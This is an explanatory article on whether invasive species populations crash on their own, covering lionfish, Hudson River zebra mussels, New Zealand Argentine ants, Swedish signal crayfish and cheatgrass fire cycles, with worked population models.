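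The first sign of recovery came in October 2018, when young fish made up 17 per cent of the sample, compared with 12 per cent in October 2014. The sample was small, at 543 fish, and because the population had lost three quarters of its members, even a normal share of young meant few young fish. At the annual spearfishing tournaments, divers took an average of 24.9 lionfish per reef in 2017, 13.9 in 2018 and 9.5 in May 2019. Harris and colleagues expected recovery to be delayed while the new generation grew up, and thought a lasting crash unlikely because larvae can drift in from elsewhere. By their last counts, the decline on the reefs fell short of the 90 per cent that Simberloff and Gibbons require for a crash, and was too recent to show whether it would last. Farther south, the invasion is still expanding. *Cryptobenthic reef fishes may not be safe from invasive lionfish* (2026) reports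 that lionfish have appeared along about 60 per cent of Brazil's coastline in the past five years.

### Replacement by a later invader

A boom may end when another invader arrives. Zebra mussels spread readily, so they often reach a lake before the closely related quagga mussels and multiply there. Quagga mussels spread less easily and tend to arrive a few years later, but they usually outcompete the zebra mussels and displace them. The zebra mussel population then goes through what looks like a textbook solitary boom-bust.

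A lake does not recover when quagga mussels replace zebra mussels. According to Strayer and colleagues, this replacement across much of the Great Lakes vastly increased the total number of mussels and their effects on the rest of the ecosystem. A survey of only one species could miss this. In a hypothetical lake where zebra mussels fall from 1,000 to 50 per square metre while quagga mussels rise from none to 3,000, a biologist who counts only zebra mussels will report a 95 per cent bust, although the lake now has about three times as many mussels. A species that outcompetes another by surviving on less food can also leave less food for native animals than its predecessor did.

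Later invaders have displaced earlier ones among plants, insects, crustaceans and rats as well. Some ecologists have suggested that species that spread well tend to compete poorly. If that is generally true, the first invaders to reach a place will often be the least able to compete with later ones, and frequent new arrivals will cause many busts that do not benefit native species.

A rival is easiest to identify as the cause of a decline when, in many places, the first species declines soon after the rival arrives. Zebra mussels have often declined this way after quagga mussels arrived. Without such a pattern the cause can remain in doubt, as it does for the collapse of Argentine ants in parts of New Zealand.

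## Native species that adapt, and whether harm fades with time

Enemies and rivals help native species mainly by making an invader scarcer. But an invader can stay as common as ever and still do less harm, because its own body changes or because native species learn or evolve to cope with it. A formula that Parker and colleagues proposed in 1999 keeps these possibilities apart:

I = R × A × E

An invader's total impact is I = R × A × E, where R is the size of its range, A is its average abundance per unit of area and E is the effect of each individual. If introduced geese occupy 100 square kilometres at 20 geese per square kilometre, and each eats 50 kilograms of native plants a year, the total loss is 100 tonnes a year. Halving any one of the three numbers halves the loss.

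An invader's impact depends on its range, its abundance and the effect of each individual. Control workers in Brazil reduced the malaria mosquito's range to nothing. In central California, native shore crabs returned to their former numbers after the invasive European green crab became less abundant. Of the three factors, only the effect per individual can shrink while the invader shows no sign of a bust.

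The formula assumes that every individual adds the same amount of harm. Strayer (2020), in *Non‐native species have multiple abundance–impact curves*, separates the average effect, which is the total harm divided by the number of animals, from the marginal effect, which is the harm that one more animal adds. His example is the clearing of phytoplankton, the drifting algae of open water, by zebra and quagga mussels. If the mussels filter F per cent of the water each day, he takes the algae that remain to be roughly

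C_after = C_before (0.2 + 0.8e^(−0.0347F))

| Water filtered per day | Fall in phytoplankton |
|---|---|
| 10% | 23% |
| 20% | 40% |
| 50% | 66% |
| 100% | 78% |
| 200% | 80% |

Halving filtration from 20 to 10 per cent restores more than two fifths of the algae the mussels had removed, but halving it from 200 to 100 per cent restores almost none. A bust of the same proportion can therefore help one lake recover and make no visible difference in another.

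An invader's place in the food chain also seems to matter. UMass Amherst reports an analysis by Bradley and colleagues of 1,258 cases from 201 papers, in which invaders on the same level as the natives did harm in proportion to their numbers. Invaders higher up the chain did most of their damage early, while they were still scarce. If that holds within a single place, a predator's numbers would have to fall very far before the harm to its prey eased much. Strayer objects that such patterns combine data from different places and do not necessarily predict what happens when an invader declines in one place.

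### Native species that change

Cane toads are poisonous to most of the Australian snakes that try to eat them. In 2004 Phillips and Shine published measurements of preserved snakes of four species, collected over more than eighty years. In the two species most at risk, snakes from places where toads had been present longer had smaller heads relative to their bodies. The two species at little risk showed no consistent change, which makes a general cause such as climate less likely. Strayer, Eviner and colleagues explain in *Understanding the long-term effects of species invasions* that a small head is an advantage because the snake cannot swallow a toad large enough to kill it.

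Nunes and colleagues (2014) looked for a similar change in an Iberian water frog whose tadpoles are eaten by the introduced red swamp crayfish. They raised tadpoles from populations that had lived with the crayfish for 20 or 30 years and from populations that had never met it. Tadpoles from the uninvaded populations became less active when a crayfish was near. Those from the long-invaded populations stayed still all the time, and tadpoles from one of these populations also grew deeper tails when crayfish were present.

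Langkilde (2009) compared fence lizards from parts of the southern United States that fire ants had reached at different times, or not at all. Lizards whose populations had lived longer with the ants were more likely to twitch them off and run away, and had longer hind legs.

All three studies measured the native animals, not the invader's numbers, so they cannot show whether the invader declined. There is little reason to expect that it would. A snake that stops trying to eat large toads does not reduce the number of toads. Tadpoles that escape crayfish leave them with less food, but crayfish eat many other things. In these cases E falls, but only for the species that has adapted.

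Native species can also evolve to exploit an invader, which could reduce its abundance. The Australian soapberry bug feeds on seeds through a long beak. After the balloon vine, an invasive climber, arrived in about 1965, the beaks of female bugs grew longer. Long-beaked bugs collected from the vine damage its seeds more than short-beaked bugs from native plants do. This greater damage does not by itself show that the vine has become less abundant, and the same limit applied to the evidence on stiltgrass and its fungi.

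Some species adjust to invaders without evolving. The water flea *Sida crystallina* makes haemoglobin in the oxygen-poor water under mats of introduced water chestnut. Whole communities can also shift, as species that tolerate the invader replace those that don't. In several North American lakes, the phytoplankton shifted towards cyanobacteria that zebra mussels do not eat. Measuring only the quantity of phytoplankton in such a lake might suggest a recovery, even though the species present before the mussels had become less common. In 2006, Strayer, Eviner and colleagues had many examples of native species responding to invaders, but they did not know how often the responses were strong enough to reduce the damage materially.

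### The zebra mussels of the Hudson River

Biologists first saw zebra mussels in the Hudson in 1991. According to Strayer's *Zebra mussels losing their grip; Hudson River ecosystem rebounding*, by the end of 1992 the mussels outweighed all the other animals in the river and were filtering a volume equal to the whole river every one to two days. Plankton fell by 50 to 90 per cent. *Long-term responses of native bivalves (Unionidae and Sphaeriidae) to a Dreissena invasion* (2018) reports that by 2000 the river's native mussels and clams had fallen to between 0 and 35 per cent of their former densities.

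Strayer, Cid and Malcom (2010), in *Long-term changes in a population of an invasive bivalve and its effects*, found that nearly all the bottom-dwelling animals in deep water declined by 80 to 99 per cent over about eight years, while those in the shallows near the shore did not decline.

Then the mussels began to die much younger. Annual mortality rose from 46 per cent to more than 99 per cent over twenty years, partly because blue crabs were eating far more of them. Yet Strayer and colleagues report that the number of mussels in the river did not change in response, because enough young ones settled to replace the dead.

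A mussel population can hold steady even when 99 per cent of its animals die each year, if enough young replace them. A bed of 1,000 mussels must gain 460 young a year if 46 per cent die and about 990 if 99 per cent die, which is only a little more than twice as many. The young also seem to do better when mussels are less crowded, so the deaths of older animals may have made room for them.

Heavier mortality had a much greater effect on the mussels' ages. About 16 of every 100 mussels would survive another three years at the early death rate, compared with one in a million at the later rate. The American Museum of Natural History's *New Surprises from an Old Foe, the Zebra Mussel* reports that in about 2005 the researchers noticed that the mussels they were collecting were about two years old instead of about seven, which is roughly as long as a zebra mussel can live.

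The sources differ slightly on whether numbers held steady. In 2010 Strayer, Cid and Malcom thought that the population "may also have fallen", and the museum's article describes it as shrinking. But a 27-year record of the river shows strong cycles in the number and size of adult mussels, as eight unusually large generations came and went. A few years of falling numbers after one of these peaks could easily be mistaken for a lasting decline. The later, longer records deserve more weight, and they suggest large swings without a lasting fall.

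The effect of each mussel did fall, because small mussels filter much less water than large ones. The whole population's filtration dropped by 82 per cent. At that rate, the mussels would take about six to eleven days to filter a volume of water equal to the river's, instead of one or two. By the equation above, which is only a rough guide to a tidal river, the loss of phytoplankton would shrink from between 66 and 78 per cent to between 21 and 37 per cent. Small mussels also eat smaller food, and zooplankton, the larger plankton, increased sharply in about 2005. *Has the Hudson River fish community recovered from the zebra mussel invasion* reports that the biomass of zooplankton and of deep-water bottom animals, each of which had fallen by about half, rose towards pre-invasion levels.

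The recovery was real, but it seems to have come mostly from changes in the mussels and little from adaptation by the species they harmed. Strayer, Solomon and colleagues (2018), in *Long‐term research reveals multiple relationships between the abundance and impacts*, found only slight evidence that the river was becoming more resistant to the mussels. Their models of the damage often improved once they included the mussels' body size and filtration rate.

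Native species may still have caused some of the change in the zebra mussels. Blue crabs could have learned to hunt them, but crabs account for only part of the deaths, and Strayer's group was still looking for the other causes when he wrote his account for the public. It is also unclear why native mussels and other bottom animals stopped declining in about 2000, some five years before the researchers noticed the shift in the zebra mussels' ages. Zebra mussel survival may already have been dropping by 2000, or something else may have helped the native animals first.

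In Long Point Bay, on the Canadian shore of Lake Erie, three species of duck gathered to feed on zebra and quagga mussels and appear to have reduced them. Duck use of the bay rose from 43,200 bird-days in 1986, before the mussels arrived, to 3.6 million in 1997, and mussel biomass fell by 83 per cent. The ducks could not have evolved much in eleven years, and came because there was more food.

Strayer does not take the recovery in the Hudson as proof that invaders become less harmful with time. He did not know whether it would last, and he points out that the mussels had by then caused twenty years of ecological change and economic damage, which he says nobody would overlook if a factory had done it.

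### Harm that grows while numbers hold steady

Some effects build up. Dying mussels leave shells that cover the bed of a lake or river and change the habitat of the animals there. In Strayer's 2020 model, the weight of shell on the bed, S, follows

dS/dt = P − kS

where P is the weight of new shell added each year and k the rate at which shell dissolves. Take a steady population that adds 1 kilogram per square metre a year. In a lake with hard water, where k is 0.05, the bed holds 1 kilogram after one year, 4.4 after five and 12.6 after twenty, and it is still on its way to a limit of 20. In a river with faster-moving, less hard water, where k is 2, the shells level off at half a kilogram within about two years. The same number of mussels ends up with forty times as much shell in one place as in the other, and in the lake most of the increase comes after the first decade.

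Invaders can evolve as well. In a Texas garden, researchers grew Chinese tallow trees from North American and Asian seed. The North American trees grew faster and contained less tannin, which defends against insects. This fits the idea that invaders with few enemies evolve to invest less in defence and more in growth. Faster-growing trees may do more harm to their neighbours.

### Comparing old invasions with new ones

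When fire ants invaded an area of Texas, native ants and other insects declined steeply, but twelve years later they were back at their former levels. A survey at only one of these times would have missed either the decline or the recovery. Strayer, Eviner and colleagues found 199 studies of invaders' effects in nine journals from 2001 to 2005. In 40 per cent of the studies, the researchers did not state how long the invader had been present, and few of the 199 included sampling at more than one point in time.

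Following one place for decades is slow and expensive, so ecologists often compare places that the invader reached at different times and treat the differences as changes over time. They call such a set of sites a chronosequence. The method works only if the sites were alike before the invader came. For example, if a weed eliminates one native plant species from each meadow every four years but reached the meadows with the most native species first, the meadows invaded longest could still have the most species, which would hide the harm.

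| Years since the weed arrived | Native species before | Native species now |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30 | 29 |
| 20 | 40 | 35 |
| 40 | 50 | 40 |

Every meadow is losing species at the same steady rate, but a botanist who has only the last column, with its 29, 35 and 40 species, may well conclude that native plants recover with time. Strayer found the same problem when he plotted harm against abundance for imaginary lakes that differed in their sensitivity to an invader. A line through all the lakes could slope the opposite way from the relationship within each lake.

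Comparing each site with an uninvaded neighbour helps, but the neighbour may have escaped invasion because it was different to begin with. A bias in the opposite direction makes old invasions look worse than they are, because researchers tend to find the ones that are still there and miss places where the invader has died out.

Dostál and colleagues (2013) compared Czech grasslands that giant hogweed had occupied for different lengths of time, up to 48 years. The number of native plant species and the productivity of the vegetation fell at first and recovered after about 30 years of invasion. The study compared different sites rather than following the same ones over time, so other differences between the sites could have contributed to the pattern. The recovery is somewhat more plausible because soil organisms that harm hogweed build up in fields it has held for decades, which could weaken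 the plant over time.

Karatayev and Burlakova provide stronger evidence because they traced changes over time in each of seven shallow lakes that zebra mussels had invaded. The effects were strongest within five to ten years of the mussels' arrival. The plankton then partly recovered, except in four lakes where quagga mussels took over.

None of these cases can show what invaders usually do. Iacarella and colleagues (2015) wrote that a general pattern of impact over time "remains to be tested". Thakur, Gu and colleagues have since pooled 2,223 measurements of effect from 775 studies around the world in *Invasion impacts in terrestrial ecosystems* (2025). Native plant diversity declined more where an invasive plant had been present longer. Effects on the soil, such as shifts in carbon and nutrients, tended to weaken with time (University of Bern, *Global study reveals tempo of invasive species‘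 impacts*, 2025).

This is the broadest evidence available, but more than three quarters of the studies concern plants, so we can learn little from it about animals such as mussels or toads. The trend with time also comes from comparing different invasions, so it could contain the same error as the meadow comparison. Even so, the trend is hard to dismiss. Speek and colleagues found that introduced plants in the Netherlands dominate less often the longer ago they arrived, which suggests that older invaders should do less harm, not more. One explanation is that native plants disappear from a site one by one and return slowly, so losses accumulate even under a weaker invader.

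Monitoring records from European rivers and other fresh waters avoid part of the difficulty, because biologists sampled these waters repeatedly over several decades. A meta-analysis of the records found that the abundance and variety of native invertebrates, such as insects, snails and worms, often stayed stable or increased in the first five years after a non-native species appeared. After that, the effects were mostly negative. The range of roles that the native animals fill in the ecosystem changed less at first but also declined.

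The mild early effects are unsurprising if the invaders were still scarce, and the early gains may only mean that conditions were good for all species, native or not. Pollution and climate also change at a monitored site while the invader spreads, and they may have caused some of the later decline. The records also don't rule out a later recovery like the one in the Hudson.

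## Collapses whose cause is disputed

People who argue that invaders disappear on their own tend to cite the same few collapses. These cases differ in how well researchers measured the decline, whether control or habitat change could explain it, which causes researchers tested, and whether the species later recovered. Simberloff and Gibbons found that ecologists often blame disease for such collapses but rarely study the causes with experiments or quantitative data.

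### Canadian waterweed in Britain

Observers first noticed Canadian waterweed in Britain in 1842, in Scotland. It soon grew thickly across much of Britain and Ireland and blocked boats on some stretches of the Thames. According to *Different bacterial and viral pathogens trigger distinct immune responses*, it then declined suddenly, and within 15 years it had disappeared from many regions and waterways.

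The reported decline would meet almost any criterion for a bust, but the evidence is descriptive. People probably wrote about the weed mainly because it was a nuisance, so once it stopped blocking boats it could drop out of the record while still growing on the river bed.

Deliberate control is an unlikely cause of Canadian waterweed's collapses, because the plant regrows from broken pieces of stem and cutting tends to spread it. Competition from Nuttall's waterweed, a close relative, is also unlikely, because it has replaced the plant in many British waters only since the 1960s. The plant may have used up some nutrient in the mud, or diseases may have built up, but Simberloff and Gibbons call its repeated collapses unexplained. Inevitable ageing of the species cannot be the cause, since the plant is still highly invasive in New Zealand.

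Botanists could still test the two remaining explanations by planting cuttings in mud from waters where the weed has collapsed. Disease would be the more likely cause if sterilising the mud made the cuttings grow better, and nutrient depletion would be more likely if adding nutrients did.

### The giant African snail

The giant African snail, a large crop pest that people have carried to many Pacific islands, is the other species that Simberloff and Gibbons describe as typically expanding and then declining fast. They think disease may be the immediate cause of the decline. Cooling, Gruber and colleagues (2017), in *Bacterial diversity and virus discovery in the invasive yellow crazy ant*, also list a disease syndrome in this snail among the known collapses, and add that researchers often cite pathogens as an explanation but rarely investigate them. Sick snails in a shrinking population are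 weak evidence by themselves that disease caused the decline, because crowded or hungry animals fall ill more easily.

Declines in the Pacific are harder to explain because, from the 1950s onwards, governments released the rosy wolfsnail, a predatory American snail, on many of the islands to kill the giant snails. Even if the giant snails on one of those islands carried diseases, it is unclear whether their decline was spontaneous. Counts from before and after the peak on islands where nobody released a predator would be useful evidence.

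### Argentine ants in New Zealand

The Argentine ant forms enormous colonies that push out other ants. It was first detected in New Zealand in Auckland in 1990 and then spread to much of the country. Cooling, Hartley and colleagues (2012), in *The widespread collapse of an invasive species*, revisited sites of past infestations and found that the ants had collapsed at 40 per cent of them. They estimated that populations survived for 14.1 years on average (95 per cent confidence interval 12.9 to 15.3). Live Science's *Invasive Ants Wave White Flag in New Zealand* reports that 60 of the 150 populations had gone and more than 30 others were small.

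The university's press release, *Populations of invasive ants die out naturally* (2011), presented this as saving millions in control costs. Within ten days Landcare Research, a government research institute, disputed the release in *Invasive ants not dying out, just moving on* (2011). The institute's ecologist Darren Ward pointed out that Argentine ants often move their nests, that householders and pest companies had probably treated some of the sites, and that a search with current methods had only a 50 to 60 per cent chance of finding the ants where they were present.

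Ward's last objection could explain the whole result, depending on how often the surveyors searched each site. The table shows the true collapse rate that would make 40 per cent of sites appear empty if each search had an independent 50 to 60 per cent chance of finding a surviving population.

| Searches per site | Occupied sites missed | True rate of collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40–50% | 0% |
| 2 | 16–25% | 20–29% |
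| 3 | 6–13% | 31–36% |

Native ant communities provide evidence that many of the collapses were real. Cooling's thesis, *Variation in the Persistence and Effects of Argentine Ants*, reports that other ants foraging above ground were fewer in number and species where Argentine ants were abundant. Yet the ant communities at formerly invaded sites in Auckland were indistinguishable from those at sites Argentine ants had never reached. That would be surprising if large numbers of Argentine ants were still there. But it does not show whether they died out, moved nearby or were poisoned by householders.

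The survival time is also less certain than its narrow interval implies. No population in the country could have been much more than 20 years old at the time, and ants were still present at 60 per cent of the sites. The average therefore depends heavily on assumptions about populations that had not yet died out. Populations survived longer in warmer and drier places, but only by a few years.

In California the same species has retreated much more slowly. Surveyors at Stanford University's Jasper Ridge reserve search an average of 288 sites twice a year and record which ants they see within 20 metres. Stanford News' *Stanford survey suggests climate change has reduced the presence of invasive Argentine* (2021) reports that between 1994 and 2020 the area with Argentine ants shrank by 30 per cent in the autumn surveys and 27 per cent in the spring ones, while the distribution of native winter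 ants grew by 70 per cent. The record is long and well measured, but it covers area rather than the number of ants, and the decline is far short of a collapse. In southern California, surveys of isolated patches of natural habitat found more Argentine ants in 2017 than in 1996.

### The search for a virus

Disease was the leading suspected cause in New Zealand from the start. *Invasive ants carry novel viruses in their new range* reports a previously unknown virus, LHUV-1, in Argentine ants from Argentina, Australia and New Zealand. The New Zealand ants also had a strain of deformed wing virus, which kills honeybees. Both viruses appeared to be multiplying inside the ants. Because an ant can pick up a virus in its food without being infected, Baty, Bulgarella and colleagues (2020) recommend checking that a virus is multiplying before calling an ant a true host. But a multiplying virus may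 do little harm, and Science News' *Invading Argentine ants carry virus that attacks bees* noted that nobody yet knew whether LHUV-1 made the ants ill.

The question was still open nine years later. In *Variable viral loads and immune response* (2024), Felden, Baty and colleagues tested ants from Argentina and four invaded regions for 15 viruses. High viral loads were common in the introduced populations, whose immune genes were also more active. Higher loads tended to go with more immune activity, but not consistently across regions, and the effect on colonies remains unclear.

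These results weaken the simplest version of the disease explanation. Felden and colleagues sampled living colonies, so Argentine ants can carry heavy infections without immediately dying out. To link a virus to the collapses, researchers would need to show that colonies with high viral loads later disappeared more often than neighbouring colonies with low ones. The study compared regions at one time and did not track the survival of colonies. The evidence is no better for the big-headed ant, another invader whose outbreaks on islands such as Hawaii have ended in large declines. *Five novel RNA viruses of the invasive big-headed ant (Pheidole megacephala)* calls the mechanisms unclear.

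### Inbreeding and low diversity

Genetic work suggested that New Zealand's Argentine ants came through Australia and probably descended from a single nest. Zee News reported that Phil Lester, who led the research, thought this lack of genetic diversity was the most likely reason for the collapse, because it makes a population less resistant to disease. But the same uniformity may have helped the ants to invade. According to Science Media Centre's *Invader ants don't last in New Zealand*, ants from different colonies rarely fight each other and even switch colonies, so they can put their energy into displacing other species.

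Low diversity also does not by itself explain why these ants collapsed after about 14 years. Argentine ants reached Europe and the United States by the early twentieth century, and Felden and colleagues describe introduced populations as generally less diverse than those in Argentina. Low-diversity populations have therefore persisted for a century in some places. If low diversity contributed to the collapse in New Zealand, something else, such as a new disease or an unsuitable climate, must have acted with it.

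A standard formula from population genetics shows why inbreeding alone does not readily produce a boom followed by a bust. In a population of N breeding animals that mate at random, the share of genetic variation left after each generation is

1 − 1/(2N)

A founding pair loses a quarter of its genetic variation in the first generation. If the population then grows tenfold every generation, to 20, 200, 2,000 and so on, it loses less than 3 per cent of the remainder. If it stays at 20 for twenty generations, it loses 40 per cent of the remainder. Most of the loss therefore happens before or during the lag before the boom. A population that has boomed has already survived its worst inbreeding, unless it has broken up into small, isolated patches.

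Strayer and colleagues describe several ways genetic harm could be delayed. Selection can hold off the effects of inbreeding for a time. Genes that helped the founders spread may become a disadvantage once the habitat is full. If more of the same species arrive from a different source, they may interbreed with the established population and produce less fit offspring, though this can take many generations to show because combinations of genes that worked well together break up slowly. A genetically uniform population may also do well until it meets a disease or an extreme season to which every member is vulnerable. Researchers suspected something like this in an invasive blackberry in Australia, which has little genetic variation and sets seed without fertilisation.

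Some of the most successful invaders have almost no genetic variation. Examples include the mud snails that have spread across Europe and Japanese knotweed, which spread across much of Britain by regrowing from fragments of what is essentially one plant. Low genetic diversity is therefore a poor predictor of collapse, and finding it in a collapsed population does not establish that it was the cause.

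### Competitors that arrived later

Simberloff and Gibbons concluded that competitors introduced after the invader had probably caused several crashes that seemed spontaneous. This cause is easy to miss if nobody records the competitor, as when a survey counts zebra mussels but not quagga mussels.

The crested myna, an Asian member of the starling family, may be such a case. People brought it to Vancouver in the 1890s, and rough estimates of its peak in the 1920s and 1930s run as high as 20,000 birds. The last ones there died in 2003, so the decline was not a low point in a cycle. The usual explanation is competition from European starlings, which nest in the same kinds of holes and reached Vancouver around the middle of the twentieth century.

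However, if the early estimates are even roughly right, the myna population had already fallen substantially before starlings became common. Mynas also left their eggs uncovered for longer than starlings did, a habit better suited to the warm climate they came from, and the growing city replaced farmland where they had fed. Starlings may have finished off a population already in decline. Vancouver had the only large population of crested mynas in North America, so biologists had no starling-free population on the continent for comparison.

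*Propagule Pressure and Climate Contribute to the Displacement of Linepithema humile* describes an experiment in which researchers used insecticide to remove Asian needle ants from some of the plots where they had displaced Argentine ants, and left other plots untreated. Before treatment, no Argentine ants came to the baits in the needle ants' plots. Fourteen days after treatment, they were at half the baits in the treated plots and at none in the untreated ones. The experiment was small, with only 12 baits in the treated plots at the last count, and a return within two weeks shows only that Argentine ants can move back in from nearby. But it is direct evidence that the needle ants had been keeping them out.

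### Crayfish in Sweden and Finland

Swedes and Finns stocked their lakes with signal crayfish from North America after crayfish plague had killed many of the native crayfish. Sandström and colleagues (2014) studied 44 introduced populations in Swedish lakes. According to the summary in *Evolution of prudent predation in complex food webs*, 18 of them (41 per cent) collapsed after an average of 10.8 years and did not recover. Strayer and colleagues note that Sandström's group identified collapses by regime-shift detection as well as by the fall from the peak. These declines are therefore better measured than the others here, although both methods can give false alarms.

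The plague is an unlikely cause. *The Impacts of Invasive Crayfish and Other Non-Native Species* explains that the parasite evolved alongside North American crayfish and is typically harmless to them. In Turkey, where the crayfish were susceptible, the harvest fell from 5,000 tonnes in 1984 to 320 tonnes in 1991 after the plague arrived. Sandström's group dismissed both the plague and predation by eels. *Evolution of prudent predation in complex food webs* points to overexploitation instead. In its mathematical model, an invader wipes out its own food during the boom. If that happened in the Swedish lakes, they resemble St Matthew Island, but a model of hypothetical food webs cannot show that the crayfish ran out of food.

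People also catch and eat signal crayfish, and too much fishing would produce the same curve. Strayer and colleagues cite Jussila and colleagues (2014) as an example of people accidentally reducing an invader they value by overharvesting it. Such a collapse is not spontaneous. It should also be distinguishable from one caused by a lack of food, because crayfish numbers should recover if people stop fishing but would stay low for much longer in a lake without food.

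### Finding the cause

Counts alone rarely distinguish between such explanations, but the ages of the animals often can. For example, a population of 1,000 stays the same size if 60 per cent of adults survive each year and 400 young join them. If breeding fails completely, next year's count is 600, all of them adults. If a new predator instead cuts adult survival to 20 per cent, the count is also 600, but two thirds are young. The first decline would have to be explained by food, disease of the breeding organs or loss of nest sites, and the second by deaths among adults.

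Comparing places where the population collapsed with places where it did not narrows the possible causes further. The 26 Swedish lakes whose crayfish survived are as informative as the 18 that lost them, if someone measured fishing, food and temperature in all 44 before the collapses. The time since the crayfish arrived must also be similar in the two groups, or the surviving populations may just be younger. In Wisconsin, a comparison of this kind between rocky and muddy lakes pointed to loss of shelter as the cause of the rusty crayfish collapses.

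Comparing sick populations with healthy ones can still mislead, because the sick ones may already have been failing. Researchers studied this problem in the tawny crazy ant, a South American invader in the southern United States. Every population they followed that carried a certain microsporidian, a single-celled parasite related to fungi, declined, and 62 per cent disappeared. To test whether the parasite was the cause, they introduced it into two other populations. Within seven months nearly all the ants there were infected, and within two years both populations were gone, while uninfected populations showed no tendency to decline over a similar period. In the laboratory, infected workers died too early to carry their colony through the winter, when it raises no young. The parasite also spread faster than the colonies shrank, so the ants did not escape it by becoming scarce.

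Even a well-designed study may identify only part of the cause if it starts late. Strayer and colleagues think a single mechanism rarely acts alone on an invader. Some ant ecologists suspect that several invasive ants win fights and food because they outnumber their rivals, so any setback makes them weaker competitors and reduces their numbers further. A virus or a cold spring could start such a decline, and competition from native ants could complete it. Researchers who arrived at the end would find native ants occupying the site and little trace of what started the decline.

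## Invaders that stay abundant for centuries

Rusty crayfish decline in lakes where they have no rocks to hide among, and reindeer populations can crash on islands where they live off slow-growing lichen. An entrenched invader, one that stays abundant for many generations with no lasting decline, should lack weaknesses of this kind, so the causes of busts suggest which traits to look for.

### Traits that should prevent a bust

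| Cause of decline | Trait that should protect an invader |
|---|---|
| It eats its food faster than the food grows back | A broad diet, or food that renews itself every year |
| A storm, disease or predator wipes out a local population | A large range whose parts can restock one another |
| Several bad years follow one another | Seeds or eggs that can lie dormant |
| Food is scarce, or too few animals are left to breed | Living beside people, who supply food and bring in new animals by accident |

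The list is a deduction, so it is only as good as the explanations behind it.

The ecologist Richard Levins showed in 1969 why a connected range matters. If P is the share of habitat patches that a species occupies, then

dP/dt = cP(1 − P) − eP

where e is the rate at which local populations die out and c the rate at which each occupied patch founds new ones. The share settles at 1 − e/c. If e is 0.1 a year and c is 0.5, the species occupies 80 per cent of the patches, although a typical local population lasts only ten years. If c falls to 0.12, it occupies 17 per cent, and below 0.1 it dies out everywhere. The model assumes that patches fail independently, so a connected range gives much less protection against a change that affects every patch at once.

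Dormancy protects a population through time in a similar way. If an annual plant produces 20 seeds in a good year and none in a bad one, and every seed sprouts each spring, the first bad year ends the population. If instead half the seeds stay dormant each spring and 80 per cent of those survive to the next, the number of seeds is multiplied by 10.4 in a good year and by 0.4 in a bad one. The population can then persist even if seven years in ten are bad.

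### Rats, mice and cats on islands

Rats eat almost anything, and ships carry new ones to islands. The Pacific rat has lasted on some islands for 3,000 years. Ship rats reached Lord Howe Island, between Australia and New Zealand, from a steamer that ran aground in 1918. They were still there in 2019, when a campaign to poison them began.

These dates show that the rats persisted, but hardly anyone counted rats on remote islands until recently, so the evidence that they stayed abundant is mostly indirect. For example, after people eradicated the rats on Bird Island in the Seychelles, introduced crazy ants multiplied and killed trees, crabs and birds. Spear, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *The Invasion Ecology of Sleeper Populations*, attribute the ants' increase to the loss of the rats, which had preyed on them. If they are right, the rats had been abundant enough to keep ant numbers down.

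House mice reached several subantarctic islands centuries ago and are still there, but their numbers have not been constant. As the climate warmed, the mice bred and survived better and became abundant enough to attack the eggs and chicks of seabirds. An island can therefore have had mice for two centuries but large numbers of them for only a few decades.

Feral cats arrived on Macquarie Island, in the Southern Ocean, in the early nineteenth century. Spear and colleagues report that the cats did relatively little harm to native birds for about 60 years. Then people introduced rabbits, which gave the cats another source of food. The cat population grew, killed more birds, and eliminated two native species. The cats persisted until managers removed the last of them in 2000. The wolves of Coronation Island lasted only a few years after eating most of the deer. Cats are smaller and can live on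 smaller prey, and rabbits breed much faster than deer.

Better counts exist for the brown anole, a small Caribbean lizard first recorded in Florida in 1887. Clements, Ackerman and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Native Herpetofauna Continue to Proliferate in the World's Most Invaded Herpetofauna Community*, searched 30 parks in and around Miami in 2022. Brown anoles made up 43.8 per cent of the 9,535 reptiles and amphibians they found, and lived in 97 per cent of the parks. All non-native species together had increased by 33 per cent since a matching survey in 2017. The anole was very common by 2022, but we cannot tell from two surveys how its numbers changed over the previous 130 years. Some biologists suspect that it travels on vehicles, which would keep its populations connected.

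### How cheatgrass and fire reinforce each other

Some invaders make a place unfit for themselves, as cordgrass did by raising the mudflat it grew on. Cheatgrass, a Eurasian annual that has invaded the dry shrublands of the western United States, instead changes the land in its own favour, in five steps.

1. Before the invasion, shrubs and native bunchgrasses competed for scarce water and left bare soil between them, as *Refining the cheatgrass–fire cycle in the Great Basin* explains. The gaps stopped many fires from spreading. In one common type of sagebrush, a given place burned on average once in 171 to 342 years.
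2. Around 1900, livestock and feral horses grazed the range without control. They weakened the bunchgrasses and broke up the living crust on the soil, and cheatgrass spread into the gaps.
3. Cheatgrass grows in early spring, before most native plants, then dies and dries out. The dead plants stay in place and ignite easily. According to the Great Basin Fire Science Exchange's *Refining the cheatgrass-fire cycle in the Great Basin*, dead grass accumulates during runs of wet years and burns in the dry years that follow.
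4. Fire kills big sagebrush, which may take many decades to return. Cheatgrass recovers within a few years. *Taxonomic Description of Stenodiplosis tectori n. sp* notes that a North American fungus living in the grass even helps its seeds to survive the heat.
5. The next fire is then more likely, because more of the ground carries a continuous layer of fuel.

Land dominated by cheatgrass has burned two to four times as often as native vegetation since 1980, which can greatly reduce the chance that sagebrush recovers. Suppose that sagebrush needs 60 years without fire to re-establish itself, and that fires occur at random. Land that burns once in 200 years on average has a 74 per cent chance of going 60 years without fire. The chance falls to 55 per cent if fires are twice as frequent, and to 30 per cent if they are four times as frequent.

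*Cheatgrass (Bromus tectorum) distribution in the intermountain Western United States* (Bradley, Curtis and colleagues, 2017) uses satellite images and field surveys to map where the grass covers at least 15 per cent of the ground. It does so on 210,000 square kilometres, or 31 per cent of the region. Between 2000 and 2015, this land was twice as likely to burn as the rest of the region, and four times as likely to burn more than once. Fire risk rose steeply even where cheatgrass covered only 1 to 5 per cent of the ground.

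This association does not show how much the grass depends on fire. Smith, Allred and colleagues (2023), in *Fire needs annual grasses more than annual grasses need fire*, tested that with yearly satellite maps of the Great Basin, the desert region centred on Nevada. Their maps group all annual grasses and herbs together, but introduced grasses dominated in field plots. About 87,600 square kilometres changed to annual grass at some point between 1994 and 2020, and 78 per cent of that land had not burned in the ten years before it changed. Where a change followed a fire, annual plants had covered 12.3 per cent of the ground beforehand, compared with 6.6 per cent in burned places that did not change. Fire seems to have hastened many invasions that were already under way.

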